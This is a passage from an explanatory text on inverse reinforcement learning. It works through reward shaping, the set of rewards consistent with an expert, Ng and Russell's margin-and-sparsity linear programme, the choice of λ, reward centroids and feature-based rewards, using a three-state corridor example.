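Shaping can make a reward hard to recognise. In the corridor, suppose the reward is (0, 0, 1) and the potential is the expert's values, (0.5, 1, 2). The shaped reward is then 0 for every move the expert makes, and −0.25, −0.75 and −0.5 for going left in states 1, 2 and 3, so it penalises moves in the wrong direction instead of rewarding the agent for being at the right-hand end.

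If someone now swaps the effects of the two actions and the fines attach to the moves between states, the action named "right" incurs the fines, and the agent correctly chooses "left". If the fines attach to the action names, the agent keeps choosing "right" and gets stuck in state 1. So potential shaping is safe as long as it depends on where the agent actually goes, but not once an observer has averaged it over the old transition probabilities and stored it as a table r(s, a).

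Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than scaling and shaping may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the positive result to Porteus in 1975 and call the converse partial because its proof relies on a condition on the transition probabilities.

### Changes that are harmless only here

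The step from (0, 0, 1) to (0.4, 0, 1) is neither scaling nor shaping. Both rewards make the expert go right everywhere. Now suppose the door between states 2 and 3 starts to stick, so that "right" in state 2 works only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The value of state 2 drops from 1 to 2/3. An agent with the reward (0, 0, 1) still leaves state 1, because it gains nothing by staying. An agent with (0.4, 0, 1) gets 0.8 by staying in state 1 forever and only about 0.73 by leaving, so it stays.

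In Metelli and colleagues' formula, potential shaping changes only V, while this step also changes ζ, the loss from taking another action once. The expert's choices don't show how large ζ is, but its size determines what the agent does when the alternatives become slightly more attractive.

### How much a policy rules out

For rewards on state-action pairs, observing the complete policy of an expert who never randomises does not reduce the number of unknowns. Take the reward that is 0 for the expert's action in each state and −1 for every other action, so that every alternative has an advantage of −1. Changing each of the nk rewards independently by at most d, up or down, changes each state's value by at most d/(1 − γ) and each advantage by at most 2d/(1 − γ). In the corridor, with γ = 0.5, all six rewards can therefore change by any amount less than 0.25 without making the expert suboptimal.

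The cone thus contains a small nk-dimensional box, so it has full dimension. Observing the expert does not reduce the dimension of the set of possible rewards. There are only kⁿ deterministic policies, so knowing which one the expert follows cannot determine real-valued rewards.

The cone can be a small part of the reward space even though it has full dimension. The cones of the kⁿ deterministic policies together cover the space and overlap only where there are ties, so on average each takes up 1/kⁿ of it. That share is one eighth in the corridor and about 10⁻⁶⁰ in a ten-by-ten grid with four moves. In the grid, the policy therefore rules out almost every reward one might draw at random, although all 400 reward values can still vary.

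If an optimal expert randomises, the set of rewards loses one dimension for each action beyond the first that the expert sometimes takes in each state. If it randomises over every action in every state, only the n dimensions of V are left, and every remaining reward is trivial.

### Rewards on states alone

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state removes most of the shaping freedom. The shaping term for action a is γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which can be part of a state reward only if the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action. In state 1 of the corridor, the two actions lead to states 2 and 1, so Φ₁ must equal Φ₂. In state 2, they lead to states 3 and 1, so Φ₁ must equal Φ₃. Only constant potentials remain, which reduces the shaping freedom from three dimensions to one.

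Other layouts constrain the reward less. Suppose an agent starts in an entrance hall, every action there leads to the same next room, and no door leads back. The agent receives the hall's reward once, whatever it does, so the hall's potential and reward can take any value. Skalse and colleagues note that which transformations remain possible generally depends on how the states connect. When every action has only one possible outcome and the reward may depend on the action, all of them remain possible, because the state and action together determine the next state.

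This makes state rewards look easier to recover, but the possible rewards are narrowed by the restriction rather than by the data. Skalse and colleagues point out that such a restriction may or may not be warranted. Even with it, the sizes of the margins (a and b in the corridor) remain undetermined.

### What optimal behaviour determines

Skalse and colleagues give an exact account of what data from an optimal expert determine. They assume that the expert takes every optimal action with some positive probability, so an action that never appears must be strictly worse. Starting from a true reward R₁, they prove that a second reward R₂ would produce the same policy if and only if some function Ψ on states satisfies

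E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ turns out to be the best attainable value under R₂. For rewards on state-action pairs, the slack in the inequality is ζ, so this is Metelli and colleagues' formula with ζ strictly positive for every action the expert avoids.

The assumption about ties excludes the zero reward for any expert who avoids some action. Without it, Skalse and colleagues explain, one cannot sort rewards into groups whose members are indistinguishable by behaviour. The zero reward shares an optimal policy with (0, 0, 1) and also with (1, 0, 0), but those two share none with each other, because the agent always goes right under (0, 0, 1) and always left under (1, 0, 0). The relation "could explain the same expert" is therefore not transitive.

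When rewards can also depend on the next state, even more of them satisfy the inequalities. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in either state is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. The optimal policy depends only on the average reward, which is the same for both assignments, but the averages differ if the probabilities change.

If the recordings cover only some states, the rewards elsewhere are nearly unconstrained. In the corridor example, the expert starts in state 3 and stays there for a reward of 1 per step. A reward on state-action pairs could give 100 per step in state 1, provided that the reward for taking "left" in state 3 is below −48. If the reward in state 2 is 0, the value of state 2 is 100, so leaving state 3 adds 50 after discounting, while staying is worth 2. Skalse and colleagues describe this as a requirement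 that the reward for leaving compensate for the value of the states beyond.

When the data cover every state, all rewards that satisfy Skalse and colleagues' condition have the same optimal policies in the expert's environment.

An expert who makes mistakes in a regular way reveals more than one who makes none, and the extra information comes entirely from the assumed form of the mistakes. Suppose the expert chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) is the action's advantage under the best policy and β is a known number that sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. The ratio of two actions' probabilities then gives the difference between their advantages. The observer can therefore determine the size of ζ, and only potential shaping and how to divide a reward between next states remain undetermined.

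### An expert that only trivial rewards explain

The consistent set can also be too small to be useful. For example, suppose there are two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", and the expert always switches. Switching is optimal in state 1 if V₂ ≥ V₁ and in state 2 if V₁ ≥ V₂. The differences V₂ − V₁ and V₁ − V₂ equal (R₂ − R₁)/(1 + γ) and (R₁ − R₂)/(1 + γ). Both are nonnegative only if R₁ = R₂, so only constant rewards satisfy the inequalities.

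But a preference for switching explains the behaviour. If the reward is 1 for each switch and 0 for staying, and γ = 0.5, then always switching is worth 2 and staying once before resuming is worth 1, so the expert's policy is strictly optimal. The earlier failure came from making the reward depend only on the state, because an agent that cares only about where it is will go to the better state and stay there, or be indifferent between the two. Another solution is to keep rewards on states and enlarge the state to record whether the agent has just moved.

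The corridor also has experts of this kind. For each of the eight deterministic policies, the table lists the order of the three states' values that the policy requires and the share of sampled state rewards that make it optimal. The rewards are drawn from a bell curve, as before.

| Action in states 1, 2, 3 | Required order of values | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₃ | 1/4 |
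| left, left, left | V₃ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₁ | 1/4 |
| right, right, left | V₁ ≤ V₃ ≤ V₂ | 1/6 |
| right, left, left | V₃ ≤ V₁ ≤ V₂ | 1/6 |
| left, left, right | V₂ ≤ V₃ ≤ V₁ | 1/12 |
| left, right, right | V₂ ≤ V₁ ≤ V₃ | 1/12 |
| right, left, right | all equal | 0 |
| left, right, left | all equal | 0 |

Three values can be ordered in six ways, and each order corresponds to one policy. The remaining two policies imply circular preferences. For example, an expert that goes right, left and right weakly prefers state 2 to state 1, state 1 to state 3, and state 3 to state 2, which is possible only if it is indifferent between all three.

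Komanduru and Honorio sort inverse reinforcement learning problems into three geometric cases, in one of which only the zero reward satisfies the inequalities. That case cannot arise when rewards depend only on the state and no state's reward is fixed in advance, because constant rewards then always satisfy the inequalities. At worst, the inequalities leave only trivial rewards.

### Behaviour that no reward singles out

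If the reward may depend on the action, we can make any deterministic expert strictly optimal by assigning reward 0 to its actions and −1 to all others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it consists of all policies that use only the actions allowed in each state, for some fixed list of allowed actions per state. Any such list works because we can assign 0 to the allowed actions and −1 to the others. Conversely, all optimal policies share the same action values, so whether an action is optimal in one state cannot depend on what the agent does in another.

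If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then playing rock every time is optimal too, so no reward makes the even mixture the only optimal policy.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study these limits for a designer who wants a reward that will make an agent carry out a task. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must give them all the same value from the starting state and every other policy a strictly lower value. The paper's smallest example of a task that no Markov reward can express has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, but any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states, whatever the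 transition probabilities or discount factor.

Another example from the paper is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. An observer who pools recordings from several experts could have the same problem. If some drivers always keep left and others always keep right, a reward that makes both habits optimal also permits changing sides halfway down the road, unless the state records which side the driver was on before.

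Abel and colleagues provide a linear programme that decides whether a suitable reward exists. It works as follows:

- For each acceptable policy, compute the occupancy measure (without the factor 1 − γ). Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. The value of each policy is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
- Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and every fringe policy to be worth less by at least ε.
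- Maximise ε. If the best ε is not positive, no suitable reward exists.

The fringe is enough because any other policy can reach an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in a single state, and the series has to cross the fringe on its way in. With one acceptable policy, the fringe has n(k − 1) members, the same as the number of inequalities in the theorem from 2000. The zero reward satisfies the plain comparisons here too, and ε is there to exclude it. (The rewards need an upper and lower limit, since doubling them doubles ε.)

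The same idea can test a single expert if ε is the smallest margin. In the corridor, the reward (0, 0, 1) already gives ε = 0.5. For the expert who always switches, no reward on states makes ε positive, so the test shows that only trivial rewards satisfy the inequalities.

The linear programme can be solved in polynomial time only because rewards can take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that if each reward must be 0 or 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether any reward function produces a given list of comparisons between policies, so no known method is fast in every case.

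They also ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one rose as the policies in a set differed more from one another. A set can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, because the two cones need not share a reward that passes the strict test.

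## Choosing one reward: margins, bounds and sparsity penalties

The consistent set usually contains infinitely many rewards, so Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing one of them. Their rule favours rewards that make the expert's action clearly better than the next-best action and that are zero in most states:

maximise Σ (smallest margin in state s) − λ Σ |R(s)|, with both sums running over all states,

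subject to

- margin ≥ 0 for every state and every action other than the expert's
- |R(s)| ≤ Rmax for every state.

The smallest margin in a state is the expert's margin over the best alternative there. The observer chooses λ ≥ 0, which sets the penalty on non-zero rewards, and Rmax, the largest reward allowed. The sum of absolute rewards is often written ‖R‖₁.

### What each part prevents

Without an objective to maximise, a solver may return zero or another constant reward. Maximising the margin term favours other rewards, because the margin of a constant reward is zero.

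The rule uses the smallest margin because that is the expert's margin over the best alternative. Parr's slides instead use the sum of the margins over all the other actions, which can select a different reward. Suppose one reward gives an expert margins of 1 and 1 over two alternatives, and another gives 0 and 5. The sum selects the second reward, although the expert would then be indifferent between its own action and one of the alternatives. Ng and Russell's rule selects the first.

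The inequalities prevent a large gain in one state from offsetting a loss in another. In the two-state example where the expert always switches, suppose that "stay" works every time in state 1 but only half the time in state 2. With γ = 0.5, the reward (−1, 1) gives margins of 4/3 and −2/3. Their sum is positive, so maximizing the objective alone would select this reward, even though it makes the expert's action in state 2 suboptimal. The inequalities exclude it and leave only constant rewards.

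Rmax is needed because the score grows in proportion to the reward, so without a limit there is no best answer if any reward scores above zero. It must limit the reward both above and below, because with only an upper limit, an observer of the corridor could raise the score indefinitely by making R₁ more negative, as long as λ is below 2.

The penalty is meant to produce simple rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) compares it to regularisation in supervised learning, where a similar penalty discourages needlessly complicated models. It explains that a penalty on absolute values encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

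### The linear programme

The rule is not yet a linear programme, because smallest margins and absolute values are not weighted sums of the rewards. Two extra variables per state solve this. Let t(s) stand for the smallest margin in state s and u(s) for the absolute reward. The programme is then

maximise Σ t(s) − λ Σ u(s)

subject to, for every state s,

- t(s) ≤ the margin over action a, for every action a other than the expert's
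- t(s) ≥ 0
- −u(s) ≤ R(s) ≤ u(s)
- u(s) ≤ Rmax.

The first condition keeps t(s) at or below every margin in the state. Since the objective increases with t(s), t(s) equals the smallest margin at the optimum. Similarly, u(s) is at least |R(s)|, and equals it at the optimum when λ is positive. The condition t(s) ≥ 0 also makes every margin non-negative, so we do not have to list the expert's inequalities again.

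This works because we are maximising a minimum. If we wanted to maximise the largest margin in each state, t(s) would have to stay below at least one of the margins, which is not a linear condition.

A ten-by-ten grid with four moves needs 300 variables and 700 conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) uses a similar form with an extra variable for each state's smallest margin. It lists the expert's inequalities separately and lets CVXPY handle the absolute values. CVXPY is a Python library that accepts convex problems in nearly their mathematical form. The complete programme takes about thirty lines of code.

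They see reproducibility as the main advantage of this method. A solution to a linear programme is always a global optimum, whereas most later methods solve non-convex problems, in which a search can stop at a local optimum. In neuroscience, researchers may plan further experiments around an estimated reward, so it would be awkward if a second run gave a different one.

Komanduru and Honorio describe Ng and Russell's criteria as choices made to get a unique solution, but the criteria do not always produce one. For a corridor expert who goes left in state 1 and right in states 2 and 3, the three margins add up to −2R₂ + 2R₃, which does not depend on R₁. With λ = 0 and Rmax = 1, the best score is 4, and every reward (R₁, −1, 1) with R₁ between 0 and 1 attains it, so two solvers could return different correct answers. Any positive λ forces R₁ to 0.

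### Solving the corridor by hand

For the expert who always goes right, there is only one alternative action in each state, so the smallest margin is the only margin. Adding up the three margins from the earlier table gives −2R₁ − R₂ + 3R₃. With Rmax = 1, the problem is to maximise

−2R₁ − R₂ + 3R₃ − λ(|R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃|)

subject to R₂ ≤ R₃, R₁ ≤ (R₂ + R₃)/2 and all three rewards lying between −1 and 1.

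Let us ignore the first two conditions for a moment and choose each reward separately. Lowering R₁ from zero gains 2 per unit and costs λ, so R₁ should be −1 if λ is below 2 and zero if λ is above 2. R₂ should be −1 if λ is below 1 and zero otherwise. Raising R₃ gains 3 per unit, so it should be 1 until λ reaches 3. All the resulting rewards satisfy the two conditions we ignored, so they are the solutions to the full problem:

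| λ | Reward | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 3, 2 | 6 − 3λ |
| between 1 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5, 2.5, 1 | 5 − 2λ |
| between 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 3 − λ |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

At the thresholds themselves there are ties. When λ is exactly 2, any R₁ between −1 and 0 does equally well.

Every reward in the table is −1, 0 or 1. This is typical of linear programmes, whose solutions lie at corners. Each further unit of change in a reward brings the same gain, so if a small change helps, a larger one helps more, until the reward reaches its bound or one of the expert's inequalities rules out further change. The absolute value in the penalty adds a kink at zero, the only other value at which a reward naturally settles.

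A penalty on squared rewards would shrink the rewards but not reduce them to zero, because the penalty barely grows as a reward first moves away from zero. With a penalty of λ(R₁² + R₂² + R₃²) and λ = 2, the best reward is (−0.5, −0.25, 0.75), which is proportional to the weights −2, −1 and 3. The problem would also no longer be a linear programme.

The first and third rewards in the table describe the same preferences, even though the solutions seem to get steadily simpler as λ rises. Doubling (0, 0, 1) and subtracting 1 from every state's reward gives (−1, −1, 1), and neither change affects behaviour in a process that never stops. The middle reward, (−1, 0, 1), describes different preferences. Suppose an agent could either stay in state 2 forever or take a gamble that puts it permanently in state 3 with probability 0.4 and in state 1 with probability 0.6. Under (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 1),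 it should gamble. Under (−1, 0, 1), it should stay, because the gamble is worth −0.2 per step on average and staying is worth 0. Gradually raising λ therefore changes the inferred preferences and then changes them back.

### Setting λ

Ng and Russell recommended choosing λ just below λ₀, the value above which the best reward is zero. Vaidyanath reports that they described a sudden transition at λ₀, with the best reward well away from zero below it. In the corridor, λ₀ is 3, and the solution jumps directly from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) as λ falls below 3.

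The jump follows from the same scaling argument that made Rmax necessary. Multiplying a reward by any positive number multiplies its score by that number. If the best score is positive, the solution must therefore be as large as the limit allows, with at least one state at Rmax or −Rmax. The programme never returns the tiny rewards that made strict optimality an unsatisfactory requirement. Doubling Rmax also doubles the solution and does not change the thresholds for λ. Zhu and colleagues suggest that users pick any positive number they like for Rmax.

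Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for a value of λ that is guaranteed to make the reward zero. An elementary argument gives the same value. The smallest margin in a state is at most any weighted average of the margins there. The sum of the smallest margins over all states is therefore at most a weighted sum of rewards, c₁R₁ + … + cₙRₙ, which is at most the largest |cᵢ| times ‖R‖₁. So if λ is at least the largest |cᵢ|, no reward can score above zero. Different averages give different bounds, and the formula takes the lowest. In the corridor, each state has only one alternative, so there is only one bound. The values of |cᵢ| are 2, 1 and 3, so the bound is 3.

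The formula ignores the expert's inequalities, so the reward can become zero at a smaller λ than the formula gives. In the two-state example with the unreliable "stay" action, the margins add up to (R₂ − R₁)/3 and the formula gives λ = 1/3. But only constant rewards satisfy the inequalities there, and the zero reward is the best of these for any positive λ.

In practice one can search for the threshold by solving the programme repeatedly, which accounts for the inequalities automatically. Zhu and colleagues use bisection, starting with a low and a high value of λ and solving the problem at the midpoint. If the best score is zero, the midpoint becomes the new high value; otherwise it becomes the new low one. For the corridor, starting from 0 and 4, the midpoints are 2, 3, 2.5, 2.75 and so on. The search approaches 3 from below and returns (0, 0, 1).

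Their tuning code also requires rewards to be zero or more, a restriction they recommend only when the observer has a reason for it. In the corridor, the restriction matters more than λ does, because R₁ and R₂ can no longer be negative and the solution is therefore (0, 0, 1) for every λ below 3.

### When the sparsest reward explains too little

The advice to set λ just below λ₀ works well for the expert who always goes right. It works badly for the one who goes right in states 1 and 2 and left in state 3. For that expert the margins are −R₁ + (2R₂ + R₃)/3, R₃ − R₁ and 2(R₂ − R₃)/3, with a sum of −2R₁ + (4/3)R₂ + (2/3)R₃. Solving as before gives:

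| λ | Reward | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | (−1, 1, 1) | 2, 2, 0 |
| between 2/3 and 4/3 | (−1, 1, 0) | 5/3, 1, 2/3 |
| between 4/3 and 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 |

An observer who follows the advice sets λ a little below 2 and gets (−1, 0, 0), the reward of an expert who dislikes state 1 and is indifferent to the other states. This reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour, but it does not explain why the expert turns back in state 3, since staying there would be just as good. An agent trained on this reward might walk to state 3 and never leave.

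Removing the penalty (λ = 0) gives the solution (−1, 1, 1), which again leaves the expert indifferent in state 3. This happens because the programme maximises the sum of the margins over states. Raising R₃ increases the margins in states 1 and 2 by more than it reduces the margin in state 3, so the margin in state 3 falls to zero at the solution. Only the middle range of λ gives a reward that makes the expert strictly optimal, and neither part of the rule helps the observer find that range.

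One alternative is to maximise the smallest margin in the whole environment, as Abel and colleagues' test does with ε. This is also a linear programme, with one variable t in place of one for each state. For the same expert it returns (−1, 1, −0.2), and every margin is at least 0.8. It finds a reward that makes the expert strictly optimal whenever one exists. Komanduru and Honorio's hard-margin programme has the same property, because it minimises the sum of absolute rewards while requiring every margin to be at least 1.

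### Results on grids

Ng and Russell tried the rule on a 5 × 5 grid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's public reimplementation of their experiments, describes the design. The agent starts in the lower-left square and travels to the upper-right square, which is absorbing, meaning the agent cannot leave it. The agent can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The observer knows these probabilities and the expert's policy and has to recover the reward.

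The Gradient reproduces the true reward from the paper and notes that only one state has a reward. It also reproduces the recovered rewards, which become simpler as λ increases. In Shaz-5's own run, the reward recovered from a trained agent's policy closely approximated the true one.

The experiment suits the rule, because a penalty that favours few non-zero rewards should do well when only one square has a non-zero reward. But the grid is symmetric about the diagonal from start to goal, so from any square on that diagonal, going up and going right lead to mirror-image squares. If the only reward is at the goal, the two moves are equally good, and the expert's choice has a smallest margin of zero. The margin is also zero in the absorbing square, where all actions have the same effect. Five of the 25 squares therefore add nothing to the true reward's score, and the rule may prefer a lopsided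 reward that favours the expert's side of the diagonal.

Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test on a 16 × 16 grid, with "stay" as a fifth action, a 10% chance of a random action at each step, λ = 2 and Rmax = 100. The solver took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85; this measure is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. An optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94% of the states.

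The inequalities guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal for the recovered reward in every state, so the shortfall from 100% to 94% must come from ties, or near-ties within the solver's numerical precision. In about 15 of the 256 squares, the recovered reward makes some other action as good as the expert's, and the solver for the forward problem returned that action instead. The corridor example with the expert who turns back showed the same weakness, which appears here even though the method otherwise does well.

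### Three preferences built into the rule

The rule can return only a few of the rewards in the consistent set. Suppose the true reward in the original corridor is (0.4, 0, 1), which also makes always going right optimal. Its margins add up to 2.2 and its absolute rewards to 1.4. For (0, 0, 1), the margins add up to 3 and the absolute rewards to 1. Because (0, 0, 1) has larger total margins and a smaller penalty, no choice of λ will return the true reward.

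No rule can tell these two rewards apart from the policy alone, because both produce the same policy. Any rule that returns a single reward must therefore be wrong for at least one of them. The problem with this rule is that it always resolves the ambiguity in the same direction. Whether the expert mildly likes state 1 or is indifferent to it, the recovered reward shows indifference or even dislike.

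The penalty also depends on where zero is. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 0) differ by a constant and have identical margins, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2λ for the second. The first gives 1 for each step at the right-hand end, while the second gives −1 for each step spent elsewhere. People often describe tasks in the second way. In the mountain-car task, another of the paper's experiments, the true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top of the hill. This reward is simple to describe, but a penalty on the number of non-zero rewards treats it as complicated.

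We can remove this dependence by penalising Σ|R(s) − c| and letting the programme choose c, which adds one variable. Rewards then count as simple if most states share the same value, whatever that value is. In the corridor, the solution becomes (−1, −1, 1) for every λ below 3, and the reward (−1, 0, 1) no longer appears.

Finally, the rule gives every state the same weight, however rarely the expert visits it. An expert that starts in state 3 and stays there never enters states 1 and 2, yet at λ = 0 those two states contribute 4 of the 6 points in the winning score. Calculating those 4 points requires knowing what the expert would have done there.

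Equal weights also make the recovered reward depend on how the observer divides the corridor into states. Suppose the left-hand end is recorded as two interchangeable states, 1 and 1′. From either one, "right" leads to state 2 and "left" leaves the agent in place, while "left" from state 2 still leads to state 1. The sum of margins becomes −2R₁ − R₁′ − 0.5R₂ + 3.5R₃. Although the expert and the corridor are unchanged, at λ = 0.75 the recovered R₂ changes from −1 to 0, because the weight on R₂ has dropped in size from 1 to 0.5.

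An observer could weight each state by its occupancy instead. For an expert who starts in state 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the objective becomes −0.75R₁ − 0.125R₂ + 0.875R₃. The same three rewards appear in the same order, but the thresholds move to 0.125, 0.75 and 0.875. The middle reward, (−1, 0, 1), is now the solution for 71% of the range in which the reward is not zero, up from a third.

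Ng and Russell's abstract calls their criteria ["natural heuristics"] for removing the degeneracy, and they did not claim that their rule recovers the true reward. The Gradient notes that they expected other useful heuristics to exist. They also distinguished simple rewards from rewards that are easy to learn from, and Vaidyanath lists the search for "easy to learn" rewards among their plans for future work. For example, the reward (0, 0, 1) is as simple as a non-trivial reward can be, but an agent learning by trial and error gets no signal until it first reaches state 3, which could take a long time in a long corridor.

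### Staying close to a prior guess

If the observer already has a guess R⁰ at the reward, a natural rule is to choose the consistent reward nearest to it, as in inverse optimisation. The programme minimises Σ|R(s) − R⁰(s)| subject to the expert's inequalities.

Suppose the observer of the corridor believes that both ends are attractive and guesses (1, 0, 1). This guess is inconsistent with the expert leaving state 1, which requires R₁ to be at most half of R₂ + R₃. The correction with the smallest total change lowers R₁ to 0.5. Minimizing the largest single change instead moves all three rewards by 0.25 and gives (0.75, 0.25, 1.25).

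Both corrections stop as soon as the inequality holds, so the expert ends up indifferent about leaving state 1. The rule has this drawback whenever the guess is wrong, but it returns a consistent guess unchanged. If the observer guesses (0.4, 0, 1), for example, the rule returns that reward, which Ng and Russell's rule never will, but only because the observer supplied it.

The sparsity penalty can be seen as the special case in which the guess, R⁰, is zero in every state. The observer expects most states to have no reward and needs evidence to believe otherwise. To use a different guess, one can replace λ Σ|R(s)| in Ng and Russell's objective with λ Σ|R(s) − R⁰(s)|, and the programme remains linear.

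### The penalty as a prior probability

The penalty in Ng and Russell's objective also has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose that, before seeing the expert, the observer assigns each reward a probability density proportional to exp(−λ‖R‖₁). This is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and its logarithm is the penalty −λ‖R‖₁ plus a constant.

The comparison does not extend to the whole rule. If the expert is certainly optimal and may break ties in any way, the policy rules out inconsistent rewards but gives no evidence for choosing among the rest. The most probable reward is then the consistent one with the highest prior density, which is the zero reward. The margin term moves the answer away from zero, but under these assumptions it has no basis in probability. It favors rewards that make the expert's actions much better than the alternatives.

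*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over rewards. It reports strong improvements over earlier heuristic methods. Using the average of the distribution rather than its peak avoids the problem with the zero reward.

### Reward centroids

Averaging also makes sense without probabilities, as a way to choose a point in the middle of the consistent set. Kim and colleagues credit Lazzati and Metelli (2025) with a principled method of this kind, which uses formulas for "reward centroids" to select a representative reward. A centroid is the average position of all the points in a region.

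For the corridor we can calculate one directly. Take all the consistent rewards with values between −1 and 1 and give them equal weight. For a given R₂ and R₃, R₁ can be anything from −1 to (R₂ + R₃)/2. Integrating over the region gives a volume of 2, a quarter of the cube's 8, and an average reward of

(−5/12, −1/6, 1/2).

The centroid's margins are 7/12, 5/4 and 2/3, all positive. Each margin is linear in the reward, so its value at the centroid is the average of that margin over the whole set of consistent rewards, where it is never negative. If any consistent reward makes the expert strictly optimal, the centroid therefore does too. Unlike the sparsest reward, the centroid would give the expert who turns back in state 3 a reason to do so.

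The average is also the right reward for training an agent in a new environment when one has no idea which consistent reward is the true one. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its value under the centroid equals its average value over all the candidates, and the best policy for the centroid is also the best on average. However, the centroid is rarely simple. In the corridor, it gives all three states different rewards, so an observer would have to infer from the numbers that the expert "wants to be at the right-hand end". The centroid also depends on the region, and using a ball instead of the cube would give different proportions.

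### Comparing the expert with a baseline

In their own method, Kim and colleagues instead choose a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse than the expert, and look for the consistent reward that maximizes the expert's total reward minus the baseline's. Written with occupancy measures, this objective is rᵀ(d_expert − d_baseline), which is linear in r. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

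Suppose the corridor expert starts in state 1 and the baseline chooses left or right with equal probability. The expert's occupancies of the three states are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the baseline's are 11/15, 1/5 and 1/15. The expert spends less time than the baseline in state 1 and more in the other two, with the biggest increase in state 3. For rewards on states, the rule therefore puts all the reward on state 3 and returns (0, 0, 1).

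Unlike Ng and Russell's sum, this objective ignores states that neither policy visits, but its solution depends on the baseline. If the baseline always goes left, it never leaves state 1, and the expert's occupancy exceeds the baseline's by 1/4 in both state 2 and state 3. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and all those between them are then equally optimal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may not be unique. They recommend the rule for fine-tuning language models, where the pretrained model is an obvious baseline, and suggest using a uniformly random policy when no better baseline is available.

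## Large state spaces and experts seen only through trajectories

The linear programme of the previous section has one unknown for every state and needs the expert's action in every state, which is manageable for a ten-by-ten grid. But the position and velocity of a car on a hilly road can each take any value in a range, so the car has infinitely many states, and no recording of a driver covers them all. Ng and Russell's second algorithm handles infinitely many states, and their third handles an expert known only from recordings.

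### Rewards built from features

With infinitely many states, the unknown reward is a whole function, and Juneja (2020) notes in a review of the paper that finding the most general solution would take the calculus of variations. Ng and Russell avoided this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s).

Each feature φᵢ is a known function that assigns a number to every state, and only the d weights αᵢ are unknown. For a driver, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise.

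The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so it is also linear in the weights:

V(s) = α₁V₁(s) + α₂V₂(s) + … + α_dV_d(s),

where Vᵢ is the value that the expert's policy would have if φᵢ were the whole reward. The observer computes or approximates each Vᵢ once. This means evaluating one known policy d times, and at no point does the observer have to search for a best policy. The margin of the expert's action over another action a in state s is then

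Σ αᵢ × (expected Vᵢ(s′) after the expert's action − expected Vᵢ(s′) after a), summing over i.

The bracket contains no unknowns, so each inequality is linear in d weights, however many states there are.

With one feature per state, the constraints for the corridor are the original inequalities. If the observer instead uses a single feature, the number of the state, then R = α(1, 2, 3). For the expert who always goes right, the margins in states 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5α, 2.5α and α, so every positive α explains the behaviour and only the scale of the reward is undetermined. But this narrowing comes from the observer's choice of feature, which excludes (0, 0, 1) and amounts to assuming that state 2 is better than state 1.

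### Sampled states and softened inequalities

A continuous state space still has infinitely many inequalities. Ng and Russell imposed them only on a finite sample of states, S₀.

The features may also be too few to explain the expert's behaviour. In the corridor, the expert who goes right in states 1 and 2 and left in state 3 is optimal only if R₁ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₂. With R = α(1, 2, 3), this condition becomes α ≤ 3α ≤ 2α, which holds only for α = 0. An observer who enforces all the inequalities therefore learns nothing, although the feature explains two of the expert's three choices.

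Ng and Russell let the programme violate the inequalities at a price. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the function

p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0,

so a negative margin counts double. The programme is to maximise

Σ (smallest value of p(margin) in state s), summing over the states in S₀,

subject to |αᵢ| ≤ 1 for every weight. The limit on the weights does the job that Rmax did for the tabular programme, and there is no sparsity penalty.

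For the expert who turns back, α = 1 gives margins of 4/3, 2 and −2/3. The score is 4/3 + 2 − 4/3 = 2, so the programme returns (1, 2, 3). This reward is consistent with the expert's first two choices but not the third.

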